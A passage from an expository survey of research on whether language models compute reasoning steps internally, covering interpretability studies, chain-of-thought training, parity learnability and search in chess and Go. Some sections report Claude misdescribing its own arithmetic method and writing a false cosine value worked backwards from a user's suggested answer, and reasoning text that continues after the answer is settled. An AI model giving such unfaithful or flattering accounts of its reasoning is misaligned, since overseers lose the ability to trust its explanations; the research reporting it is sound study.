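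Memorised answers could explain some of this, but probably not the gain from filler, since 500 extra positions should help little if the answer is already memorised. Memorised maths problems would not explain Astra's perfect score on chains of up to ten lookups either. Greenblatt's tables suggest that looking things up is easier than recalling them, so this score does not show that Astra can chain ten facts from memory.

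The results also don't show that width replaced depth. If Astra is a looped transformer, as reports suggest, some of the improvement may have come from longer chains of computation inside the network.

Astra's horizon also depends greatly on the kind of task:

| Task | Direct answers correct | Length at which Astra succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
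| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Crosswords | 24% | 28 seconds |
| KenKen | 15% | 15 seconds |

The longest of these horizons is almost 100 times the shortest, so a single figure of 30 minutes would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know whether Astra could fill in a grid. KenKen combines small sums with the rules of Sudoku, which Liu and colleagues use as an example of serial work. Crosswords, where the answers constrain each other, were nearly as difficult for Astra as KenKen, but that may be because of spelling or obscure clues. To find out how much of the difficulty comes from having to work in sequence, someone would have to give Astra the same puzzles and let it write out its steps.

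## When a model answers at once, has it skipped the steps?

A correct direct answer might come from steps inside the layers, from memory, or from a method people don't use. Researchers can look at the numbers inside the network to find out which. Finding an intermediate result there shows only that the information is present. If changing that result changes the answer in the expected way, the model was using it.

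### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They trained a second network to imitate Claude's feed-forward steps using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. They then traced how the features affected one another and found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

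They had found this path in the imitation, so they tested it in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. We wouldn't expect this answer if Claude had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

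This is internal decomposition, and the steps are the ones a person would take. But Lindsey and colleagues also found direct links from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so Claude was using a shortcut at the same time. They found several such paths running in parallel in almost every prompt they studied.

Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The Dallas example therefore shows that a model can take steps internally, but not how often it does.

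### Adding by two routes

Claude adds 36 and 59 by two routes in parallel, rather than column by column as people learn at school. One route gives a rough estimate: a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and gives a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The estimate only has to be less than five away from the right answer, because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart. Claude still divides the problem, though differently from how people do. Neither route needs a carry, so extra width has replaced a sequential step.

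When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carry. They suggest that a model learns to add through one process and to explain addition through another, by imitating the explanations in its training text. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of what it did.

Claude also uses these parts for other tasks. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when Claude predicted that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 gave the 9 used in the multiplication, so Claude can use the result of an addition in a later internal step.

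### When the second hop starts too late

As in the Tesla example, a model could store both facts but work out the first too late to look up the second. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They removed prompts that a model could still complete correctly without "Imagine" or without "the performer of", since its answers to those might have been guesses.

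To find John Lennon inside the network, they took the list of numbers at the word "Imagine" and inserted it into a different prompt, one that led the model to describe whatever stood at that position. If the description named Lennon, the list contained him. They looked for the final answer in the same way at the last word of the prompt. These are the average layers at which each first became readable, on questions the models answered correctly:

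| Model | Layers | Bridge readable | Answer readable | Failures that could be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62% |

The last column comes from questions where the model could recall each fact separately but failed to combine them. Biran and colleagues took the numbers at the last word from a later layer, inserted them at an earlier one, and ran the network from there. This let the network use its lower layers again, much as looping does, and it often produced the right answer.

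The result supports the idea that some second hops start too late, but probably overstates how many do. Biran and colleagues counted a failure as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer network has nearly 500 such pairs, so some of the fixes may be luck. In two of the six models, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the correct answers, so lateness can't explain every failure.

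*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same order in another trained model, where the bridge is readable by layer 5 and the second hop follows.

### Intermediate results in larger models

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for intermediate results in two much larger open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the numbers in a middle layer to show roughly which token the model would write if it stopped there.

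In one task, the models had to solve a short chain of equations, each of which needed the result of the one before. When DeepSeek V3 answered directly, the intermediate values appeared in order in successively higher layers, all at the position of the answer. It worked through the chain within one pass, though it got only 31% of the answers right.

Filler tokens raised this to as much as 61%. With 25 dots before the answer, the values still appeared in the same order through the layers, but they were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues therefore see filler as more like an ordinary single pass with extra room than a silent chain of thought. This comparison is visual and covers only one task.

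Baherwani and colleagues found information about the answer at filler positions but did not show that models use it. Brauer and colleagues tested this with pairs of questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", where only the fact differed. They copied the stored numbers at 100 filler dots from the first question into the second. The model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, and even when it didn't, that answer usually became much more likely. The filler positions therefore affect the result, although the model doesn't depend on them alone.

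When DeepSeek V3 failed to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, both numbers were usually readable but their sum was not. In those cases, the model had found the facts but failed at the addition.

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate results are easy to name, so decomposition was likely to show up if it occurred. If a network solved a problem by weighing thousands of weak interactions at once, as Simon's argument about indivisible systems might lead one to hope, this method would probably reveal no intermediate results.

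### Answers that appear before the bridge

The step-by-step picture fits longer chains of facts less well. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search for bridges on questions with up to four hops. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to four-hop questions first became readable at the last word around layer 4 on average, while the first bridge became readable at the subject of the question only between layers 5 and 6. If the model had derived the answer from that bridge, the bridge should have become readable first.

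They propose that the lower layers recall many related facts at once, including likely answers, and that higher layers pick out the relevant one. This would differ from working hop by hop. But an early answer could also be a guess from the wording, since a question that ends by asking for a language or a continent has few likely answers. In one of their tests, disturbing the early layers at the end of the question did more damage in GPT-J, the weaker of their two models, which fits the idea that weaker models rely more on such guesses.

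They found no such reversal on two-hop questions, so the earlier results still hold. Both of their models are small, and it is unclear whether a larger model would work through four hops in order.

### Looking ahead in chess

Some of the best evidence for internal steps comes from a network that doesn't use language. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 15 layers, treats each square of the board as a token, and picks a strong move in one pass.

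In one of the chess puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. A player who considered only the first move would think it just loses a knight. If the network looks ahead, it should hold some information about the rook move before it chooses the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. They replaced the network's numbers at one square with its numbers from a slightly altered board. At the square where the player's second move would land, such as h4, this replacement reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to take a 50% probability down to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's destination, the replacement at the most important other square would take a 50% probability down only to about 37%.

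They also found an attention link that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's. The link is one of about 1.5 million attention weights, and setting it to zero did about as much damage in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could identify the destination of the player's second move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of classifier on a network with random weights.

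Human players would recognise this as a form of decomposition. A move that looks like intuition can depend on a later move that the network has already worked out. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that needed looking ahead, followed only one line of play, and did not identify the full algorithm. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines, though this varies greatly between positions.

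The network can work out the right move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to favour safer moves. When the researchers pushed the network away from safer moves, it solved 72% of the puzzles.

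A wrong direct answer is therefore weak evidence that a network lacked the depth to find the right one. Language models may fail some direct-answer tests for a similar reason, but we can't conclude that from a chess network.

### Writing on after the answer is settled

If models can take steps internally, they may not always need the ones they write. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two models that write long chains of thought, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion).

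They tried to predict the model's final choice at many points in each chain, using three methods. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input. They cut the text short and forced the model to answer. They also gave the text so far to a second language model and asked whether the first had settled on an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can, the text still sounds undecided when the answer is already largely settled.

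This happened often on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that relies mainly on recall. On one question about the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the forced answers started near chance and improved as the text went on. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader of the text gained accuracy, with 0 meaning equal rates. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall test and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the two figures were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227, so its text may have lagged behind its internal state even on hard questions.

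An early answer can also change. On a Python question, R1 at first leaned towards an answer that would have been right in an older version of the language. It switched when the difference between versions came up in its written reasoning, and the probe's prediction switched at about the same time. Across the recall test, R1 reconsidered or backtracked more than twice as often per step when the probe had not been highly confident throughout.

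Still, much of the text was unnecessary. Stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on the recall test and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the science questions, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the original accuracy. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on the recall test and 30% on the science questions, so the savings depend on how much accuracy one is willing to lose.

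Larger models settled on an answer earlier. On the recall test, the probe could predict the full-sized R1's answer well from the start. For versions with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began lower and rose only late in the text, and for the smallest, with 1.5 billion, it began near chance. This fits the weak claim about scale, but Boppana and colleagues think the larger model could probably just recall more of the answers. Recalling an answer is different from doing in parallel what a smaller model does in sequence. The smaller models also came from another family, so size was not the only difference.

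A model can even produce its written steps by working backwards from an answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by five, and told it that the user had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, although the true value is about 0.76. Its internal features showed that it had divided the suggested 4 by 5.

### Changing a written step

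Xin's box-swap study suggests the opposite, because larger models were more likely to follow a wrong arrangement that Xin had inserted into their written steps. The full study covered 25 open models from four families and 1,800 problems with 2 to 24 swaps. Every prompt included three worked examples.

Suppose the boxes should hold C, B, A and D after the third swap, and Xin writes B, D, A and C instead. If the model relies on the edited text, it will apply the remaining swaps to the wrong arrangement and reach a predictable wrong answer, but if it ignores the edit, it will still reach the correct answer. Because every swap has an exact result, we can tell from the final answer whether the rest of the reasoning depends on the edit.

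Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed a rise similar to that of Qwen3 models, which went from following under a fifth of the edits to nearly all of them. Gemma 3 models followed 27% of the edits at one billion parameters and 98% at 12 billion, and Llama 3 models followed 7% at one billion and 73% at eight billion. No model returned to the right arrangement more than 6% of the time.

Small models may lose track of the boxes, so Xin also did a count limited to problems where the model's own unedited steps had been correct up to the point of the edit. Skill at tracking the boxes explains much of the trend but not all of it, because the smallest Qwen3 chat model still followed only 44% of the edits in these problems, compared with 99.6% for the largest.

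The two studies are compatible because their tasks differ. R1 could often answer a recall question before writing anything, so the text added little. None of Xin's capable models could track four or more swaps without writing, so their answers had to depend on the text. Xin explains an earlier result the same way. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models often depend less on their written reasoning, but they tested tasks where the models may not have needed it.

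However, an answer that follows the edit doesn't show that the text was the model's only source. The model may also have worked out an arrangement from the original swaps. That arrangement would conflict with the edited one, and the answer shows only which of the two the model went with.

The two-swap problems show that this does happen. The largest Qwen3 chat model solved 175 of the 300 directly, yet it followed the edit on all but about eight of the full 1,800 problems. It must therefore have followed the wrong arrangement on more than 160 two-swap problems that it could solve without writing anything. The worked examples may have encouraged this, since each line in them builds on the line before.

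With more swaps, the models' direct answers are no better than chance, so a complete hidden solution is unlikely. But the written lines also give a model extra positions to compute in, as filler does, and Xin measured only what the models wrote. A better test would look for the correct arrangement inside a model while it continues from the wrong one.

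## Why are hard tasks easier to learn when the steps are shown?

A network can have enough layers for a task, as Xin's models had for four swaps, and still never learn it, because training also has to find the right weights.

Training usually starts from random weights. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a small increase would make the network's answers to a batch of examples better or worse. It then moves every weight a little in the better direction and repeats the process thousands or millions of times. Researchers call the set of these directions the gradient. The method works only if partial progress improves the network's score, and on some tasks it doesn't.

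### When a nearly right guess scores no better than chance

The standard example is parity. Someone secretly picks 32 positions in a string of 64 bits. The network trains on many strings, each labelled by whether the secret positions hold an odd or an even number of ones, and has to learn to label new strings. Anyone who knows the positions can label a string by counting the ones in them. Constant-depth threshold circuits (TC0) can do it too, so longer strings do not require more depth.

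Suppose a network has found 31 of the 32 positions. Half the time the missing bit is a 1, which makes the answer wrong, so the network scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. As with Simon's safe without the clicks, the score doesn't show how close the network is. There are about 1.8 billion billion ways to choose 32 positions out of 64, and every wrong choice scores the same.

The gradient therefore contains almost no information about which positions are secret. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) builds on an earlier theorem that quantifies this. The gradient's variance across |H| possible secrets is at most F²/|H|, where F is a bound on how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. When the secret consists of 32 of 64 positions, the useful part of the gradient is typically less than a billionth of F. With 100,000 training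 strings, chance patterns in the data are millions of times stronger than that useful part.

Kim and Suzuki trained a one-layer transformer on 100,000 such strings, scoring only its final answer. The network learned nothing, even though it ran its layer on its own output 31 times before answering. That gave it enough sequential steps to add up the bits in pairs, so a lack of depth can't explain the failure. Replacing the repeated layer with several different ones didn't help either.

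A bigger network did little better. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) tested a transformer the size of BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters. With 32-bit strings and 16 secret positions, its accuracy was still at chance after more than two million training steps. On shorter strings that it did learn, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then quickly rose above 95%, as one would expect if a nearly correct solution gets no credit.

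### What the intermediate sums add

Both teams then showed the network intermediate results. They paired up the secret positions and labelled each pair odd or even, then did the same for groups of four, eight and so on. For 32 secret positions this gives 31 labels, the last of which is the answer. During training, the network predicted each label given the correct earlier ones, a method called teacher forcing.

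Each label depends on only two earlier items. The last label has 94 items before it, which form 4,371 possible pairs. All 31 labels together have fewer than 97,000 pairs to consider, instead of 1.8 billion billion subsets. The right pair predicts its label perfectly, so the gradient is noticeably stronger at those two positions, and each label gives feedback on its own step.

With these labels, the BERT-sized model learned the 32-bit task easily. Kim and Suzuki proved that their transformer can learn any such parity in a single update if the number of examples grows slightly faster than the square of the string's length. But they had designed the network for the task. Its attention depended only on position, and a fixed function computed the parity of two bits, so the network only had to learn which bits to combine.

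The order of learning also matters. When Kim and Suzuki scored the network on the intermediate labels but made it build on its own earlier outputs, it failed because early mistakes spoiled everything after them. It succeeded once they added a filter that switched off the later sums until the earlier ones gave useful results.

Wies and colleagues also proved a more general result for recurrent networks. Any problem in P can be learned with a polynomial number of updates if the training data include every intermediate result of a circuit that solves it. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some of these problems are impossible to learn in polynomial time from answers alone, whatever the network or training method. Cryptographers can build functions that are quick to compute with a secret key but look random to anyone without it. Making the network larger would not overcome this unless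 the increase were exponential. The theorem does not rule out a network answering such problems in one pass once it has the right weights, because it only concerns learning.

Comparing training with and without steps is also somewhat unfair, because the intermediate labels contain information that the final answers do not. Only someone who already knows the secret positions can write those labels. Parity is also hard only for some learning methods. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the secret from a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the string. It works because it compares examples with each other, whereas ordinary training averages over them.

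When parity depends on every bit in a string, a model doesn't have to discover which bits matter. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer trained on a simpler task, which amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols of a string match. The same transformer can compute the parity of a whole string without further training if it is applied repeatedly and its answers are fed back in.

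### The globality barrier

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tried to describe in general which tasks have this problem. They define a task's globality as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, reveal an amount of information about the answer that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n for inputs of length n. Parity over k secret bits has globality k when k is at most half the length of the string, because any k − 1 of those bits reveal nothing about the answer.

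In their main test, Abbe and colleagues gave a network a shuffled list of links that form either one loop of 14 points or two loops of seven. The network had to say whether two marked points were connected. A person could work this out by following the links with a finger. But any six links give no clue to the answer, so the globality is at least seven. A transformer with ten million parameters failed to learn the task in 100,000 training steps. Abbe and colleagues also tried models with 25 million and 85 million parameters, and the amount of training needed rose roughly exponentially with the size of the loops.

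They conjecture that an ordinary transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to do even slightly better than chance on a task only if the task's globality stays constant as the input grows. They prove that training fails on one variant of the loop task under idealised conditions. Letting the network write before it answers does not help in that variant if training gives no guidance on what to write. With guidance, the barrier disappears, because writing a running total lowers parity's globality to 2, and writing out the path around a loop lowers the loop task's to 3. A model trained on such paths learned the loop task easily.

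The theorem assumes a model that starts from random weights. Companies often train reasoning models by rewarding only correct final answers, but this need not conflict with the theorem, because those models have already learned from many worked solutions.

Showing the steps can also teach a model too narrow a procedure. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on paths of six links and tested it on paths of 12, keeping the number of points the same. It was perfect on the short paths and failed on the long ones. It could handle the long ones when each step could use only the question and the latest result, so it couldn't rely on its position in the chain. With the same restriction, models trained on additions of up to ten digits could add 18-digit numbers.

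### Facts that never appear together

Written steps can also help when the training data only mention closely related things together. Suppose the data cover which schools each town's children attend and which sports each school's pupils play, but never mention towns and sports together. In one town, 90% of children go to North School, where 80% play rugby, and the rest go to South School, where 20% do. The chance that a child from this town plays rugby is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. A model that names a sport directly may fall back on the overall rate for rugby, say 50%. If it first names a school and then a sport, each step uses a relationship found in the training data, and over many attempts its answer will be rugby about 74% of the time.

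In *Why Think Step by Step?* (2023), Prystawski, Li and Goodman proved that working through intermediate steps can improve a model's estimates for chains of variables. They also trained transformers on artificial data about networks of related variables, showing only a small neighbourhood of each network at a time. The models estimated relationships between variables they had never seen together more accurately if they first generated values for the variables in between. These steps helped only when the neighbourhoods matched the real relationships. Models that used steps after training on such neighbourhoods also needed much less data than models that saw all the variables at once.

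Human writing probably tends to mention only closely related facts together. An article about a poet, for example, rarely mentions state flowers. Adding parameters does not supply the missing examples that connect such facts, though a network can sometimes combine separate facts without writing out the steps, as Gemini 3 Pro did on most of Greenblatt's two-hop questions.

### One large choice or several small ones

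*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* gives a different explanation, which treats answering as choosing one of N possible answers. Suppose a model has learned from D examples and the prompts vary in d independent ways. The analysis puts the error of a direct answer at about

E = c × N<sup>2/d</sup> × D<sup>−1/d</sup>

where c is a constant. More possible answers raise the error in two ways. There are fewer training examples of each answer, so the nearest similar example is further away. The prompts that call for different answers also lie closer together, so the model's output has to change more sharply between them. Each effect contributes a factor of N<sup>1/d</sup>.

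If the model instead makes n choices in a row, with m<sub>1</sub>, m<sub>2</sub> and so on up to m<sub>n</sub> options, the error is at most

E = c × D<sup>−1/d</sup> × (m<sub>1</sub><sup>2/d</sup> + m<sub>2</sub><sup>2/d</sup> + … + m<sub>n</sub><sup>2/d</sup>)

The numbers of options multiply to give N, but their contributions to the error only add up. With 10,000 possible answers and d = 4, the formulas give:

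| Steps | Options per step | Error, in units of c × D<sup>−1/d</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 25.2 |

The best number of options per step is e<sup>d/2</sup>, or about 7.4 here, and the best number of steps is (2/d) × ln N, or about 4.6. Beyond that, each extra step adds more chances of error than it removes.

This fits the weak claim about scale. A larger model can represent more of the ways in which prompts vary, which raises the d it works with and lowers the best number of steps. If d rose from 4 to 8, the best number would fall from 4.6 to 2.3. But the task limits d, so the best number of steps for a larger model may still be more than one.

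The analysis assumes that the model already knows which next steps are plausible and that similar prompts mostly have the same answer. In one test, an image classifier's error rose with the number of categories when each category contained similar images, but stayed roughly flat when the categories were random mixtures. Parity violates the second assumption completely, because changing any one secret bit changes the answer. Parity also has only two possible answers, so under the formula, steps should make it harder. Steps therefore seem to help in at least two ways, by narrowing each choice and by making a hidden pattern possible to find.

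### Learning to multiply

When models fail to multiply short numbers, the cause is mostly their training, since even a shallow network can represent the calculation. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It was almost perfect on the sizes it had trained on and almost always wrong on larger ones, and training it on written steps did not fix its failure on larger sizes. They concluded that the models were matching familiar pieces of calculation rather than applying a general method.

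In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber taught models to multiply without writing out any steps. They first trained a model to show its working in full, then repeatedly deleted a few tokens from the start of the working and trained the model a little more, until only the answer was left. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, reached up to 99% accuracy on nine-digit by nine-digit multiplication this way, whereas ordinary training had failed beyond four digits. The same procedure let Mistral 7B solve just over half of the GSM8K problems with no written steps, though it solved more with them.

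A 2025 paper by Bai, Pres and colleagues, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, explains why ordinary training gets stuck. The last digit of a product depends on only two digits of the input. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the thousands digit of the product depends on all eight input digits, because it comes from the sum of four products of digit pairs and the carries from the right. Training gives little reward to a network that uses only some of those digits. In the experiments, networks trained the ordinary way quickly learned the digits at the ends of the product but stalled on those in the middle. They got fewer than 1% of the products entirely right, and increasing the number of layers from 2 to 12 made no difference.

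A two-layer network of the same design got every product right when Bai and colleagues gradually removed its written steps. They also trained the network without any written steps, giving it the extra task of predicting the running total behind each digit, and it reached 99% accuracy. So the network can learn without writing the steps, as long as its training points it to the intermediate results.

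The large models that multiplied almost perfectly in Baherwani and colleagues' tests had probably been trained on many worked examples of multiplication, so their success does not show that size alone solved the problem.

### Training with reasoning and running without it

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference*, argue that larger models can learn from written reasoning and then do without it. They used Qwen3 models, which have a setting that turns off the separate stretch of reasoning before the reply. They trained the models on 100,000 maths problems with the reasoning included, then tested them with it turned off. These are the shares of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME contest that each model solved at least once in 16 tries:

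| Model | Off, before this training | Off, after this training | Original model with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0% | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.6% | 86.6% | 90.0% |

The gap narrowed further at 32 billion parameters. In average accuracy per try, the 32B model came within one or two percentage points of full reasoning on GSM8K and MATH-500. On the harder contests, where the 4B model had trailed by as much as 30 to 37 points, the 32B model closed much of the gap.

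But these replies are long, and much of the reasoning seems to have moved into them. With reasoning turned off, the 4B model wrote about 9,100 tokens per AIME problem after the training, and the 14B model wrote about 10,300. The 4B model had written 3,800 before the training, and it wrote 13,200 afterward with reasoning turned on. When Wu and colleagues added examples without reasoning to the 8B model's training, its output fell from about 8,000 tokens to 1,600 and its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 43.3%, lower than before any of this training.

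The results on easier problems are better evidence that the model absorbed something from its training. On GSM8K, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 89.9% to 93.0% while its replies stayed at about 240 tokens. Training on the same problems with the reasoning removed left its accuracy at 90.0%, so the gain came from the reasoning in the training data. However, the model can still write out plenty of steps in 240 tokens.

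### Proofs without written steps

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, tested how well small transformers answer logic puzzles without writing out any steps. Each puzzle gives facts and rules, such as "if A and B are true, so is C", and the model must decide whether a particular statement follows. The training puzzles needed up to six rounds of deduction. Each training example included both a direct answer and a written proof, but the model could not read one while producing the other. Learning to write proofs could therefore improve its direct answers only through the weights that both tasks shared.

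They then tested the models on puzzles generated in a different way, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Layers | Up to 6 rounds, direct | Up to 6 rounds, written proof | 7 to 12 rounds, direct | 7 to 12 rounds, written proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| 96 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 77.8% | 96.0% |
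| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

At the proof lengths used in training, a deep enough network no longer needed to write out its proofs. On longer proofs it still did worse when it answered directly, and its improvement from 64 to 128 layers was so unsteady that it is hard to predict whether more layers would close the gap. It coped better with larger puzzles than with longer proofs. On puzzles with up to twice as many statements but no more than six rounds, the 128-layer network's direct answers were slightly better than its written proofs, at 98.9% against 97.0%.

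Depth also helped much more than width. Vompa and Tammet widened the eight-layer network in steps meant to match the parameter counts of the deeper ones. The widest scored 90.6% on proofs of up to six rounds, compared with 96.6% for a network with 16 ordinary layers. Even so, a network that answered these puzzles directly needed 48 layers to stay within one percentage point of one that wrote out the proofs, at every length up to six rounds.

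### Absorbed, not escaped

These networks seem to have learned the decomposition in training rather than done without it. When Vompa and Tammet left the written proofs out of training, extra layers stopped helping. Accuracy on proofs of up to six rounds was 65.6% with eight layers, 53.9% with 16 and 61.6% with 32. The deeper networks could perform more sequential steps, but training on answers alone did not teach them to use the extra steps.

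Intermediate results also appear inside the trained networks. In the deeper networks, a simple test on the internal numbers could increasingly identify which other statements in a puzzle were provable, although the question was about only one. The multiplication network that Bai and colleagues studied computes products of digit pairs, stores them at earlier positions and retrieves them when needed.

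The absorbed steps do not have to match the written ones. When every rule had a single condition, Vompa and Tammet's eight-layer network reached its answer in a number of layers roughly equal to log<sub>2</sub> of the number of rounds. This would fit a network that merged "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" into "if A, then C", much as the helpers in the cup game combined swaps. With three conditions per rule, merging is much harder, and the network took about as many layers as there were rounds. It may use a mixture of merging rules and working through one round at a time.

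Leela Chess Zero learned in a similar way. Its developers train the network to predict the moves that the program's own search selects. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in a single pass through the network therefore comes from training on the results of a long sequential search.

Scale would have replaced decomposition if making a model larger were enough for it to learn a task like parity or the loops from answers alone, and the model showed no intermediate results internally. The experiments on those two tasks stopped at about 100 million parameters, so they can't rule this out for today's largest models. But the useful part of the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of secret bits grows, and adding parameters does not restore it.

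## Is computing better spent on a larger model, more attempts or longer reasoning?

A developer uses training compute once, but uses test-time compute on every problem the model works on. Board games are useful for comparing the two kinds of compute because researchers can vary both and measure how often the program wins.

### Playing with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network estimates how promising each move is and how likely the player is to win. The search follows a line of promising moves to a position it has not yet examined, gets the network's estimate for it, and updates its ratings of the moves that led there. It repeats this many times, and later rounds depend on earlier results, so search adds sequential steps.

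In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also had the network play without search, always choosing the move it rated highest. Its Elo rating was 3,055, compared with 5,185 when it could search for five seconds per move. That gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Even so, it was rated nearly as high as AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which had used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

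The network gained much of this skill from search because, like Leela Chess Zero's network, it had trained on the moves that search chose. A better network then made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a chess network the results of search. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches ahead, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take about 24 years to compute one after another. They trained transformers to predict these estimates. To play, the transformer rates each legal move separately and picks the best, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

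The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memorising can't explain the result. Against other programs its rating was only 2,299. The lower rating may be partly because people and programs mostly play in separate pools, and partly because programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

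It also had some help from search while playing. In won positions it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game, so when its top five moves all looked almost certain to win, the researchers used Stockfish to confirm this and choose one.

These are the results of a tournament between chess programs, along with their puzzle scores:

| Program | Search | Rating | Puzzles solved |
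|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's network | None | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 rounds | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's network | None | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 rounds | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | None | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for training | 50 milliseconds per move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Leela's network alone played almost as well as AlphaZero did with 400 rounds of search, so a better network can replace a lot of search. But search added 440 points to Leela's rating. It is unclear whether a larger version of the transformer would catch up with Stockfish.

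Depth also mattered, but adding layers beyond eight made little difference. When Ruoss and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed, networks with two layers solved 55% of the puzzles, those with four solved 41%, and those with 8, 16 or 32 all solved about 80%.

### An exchange rate for Hex

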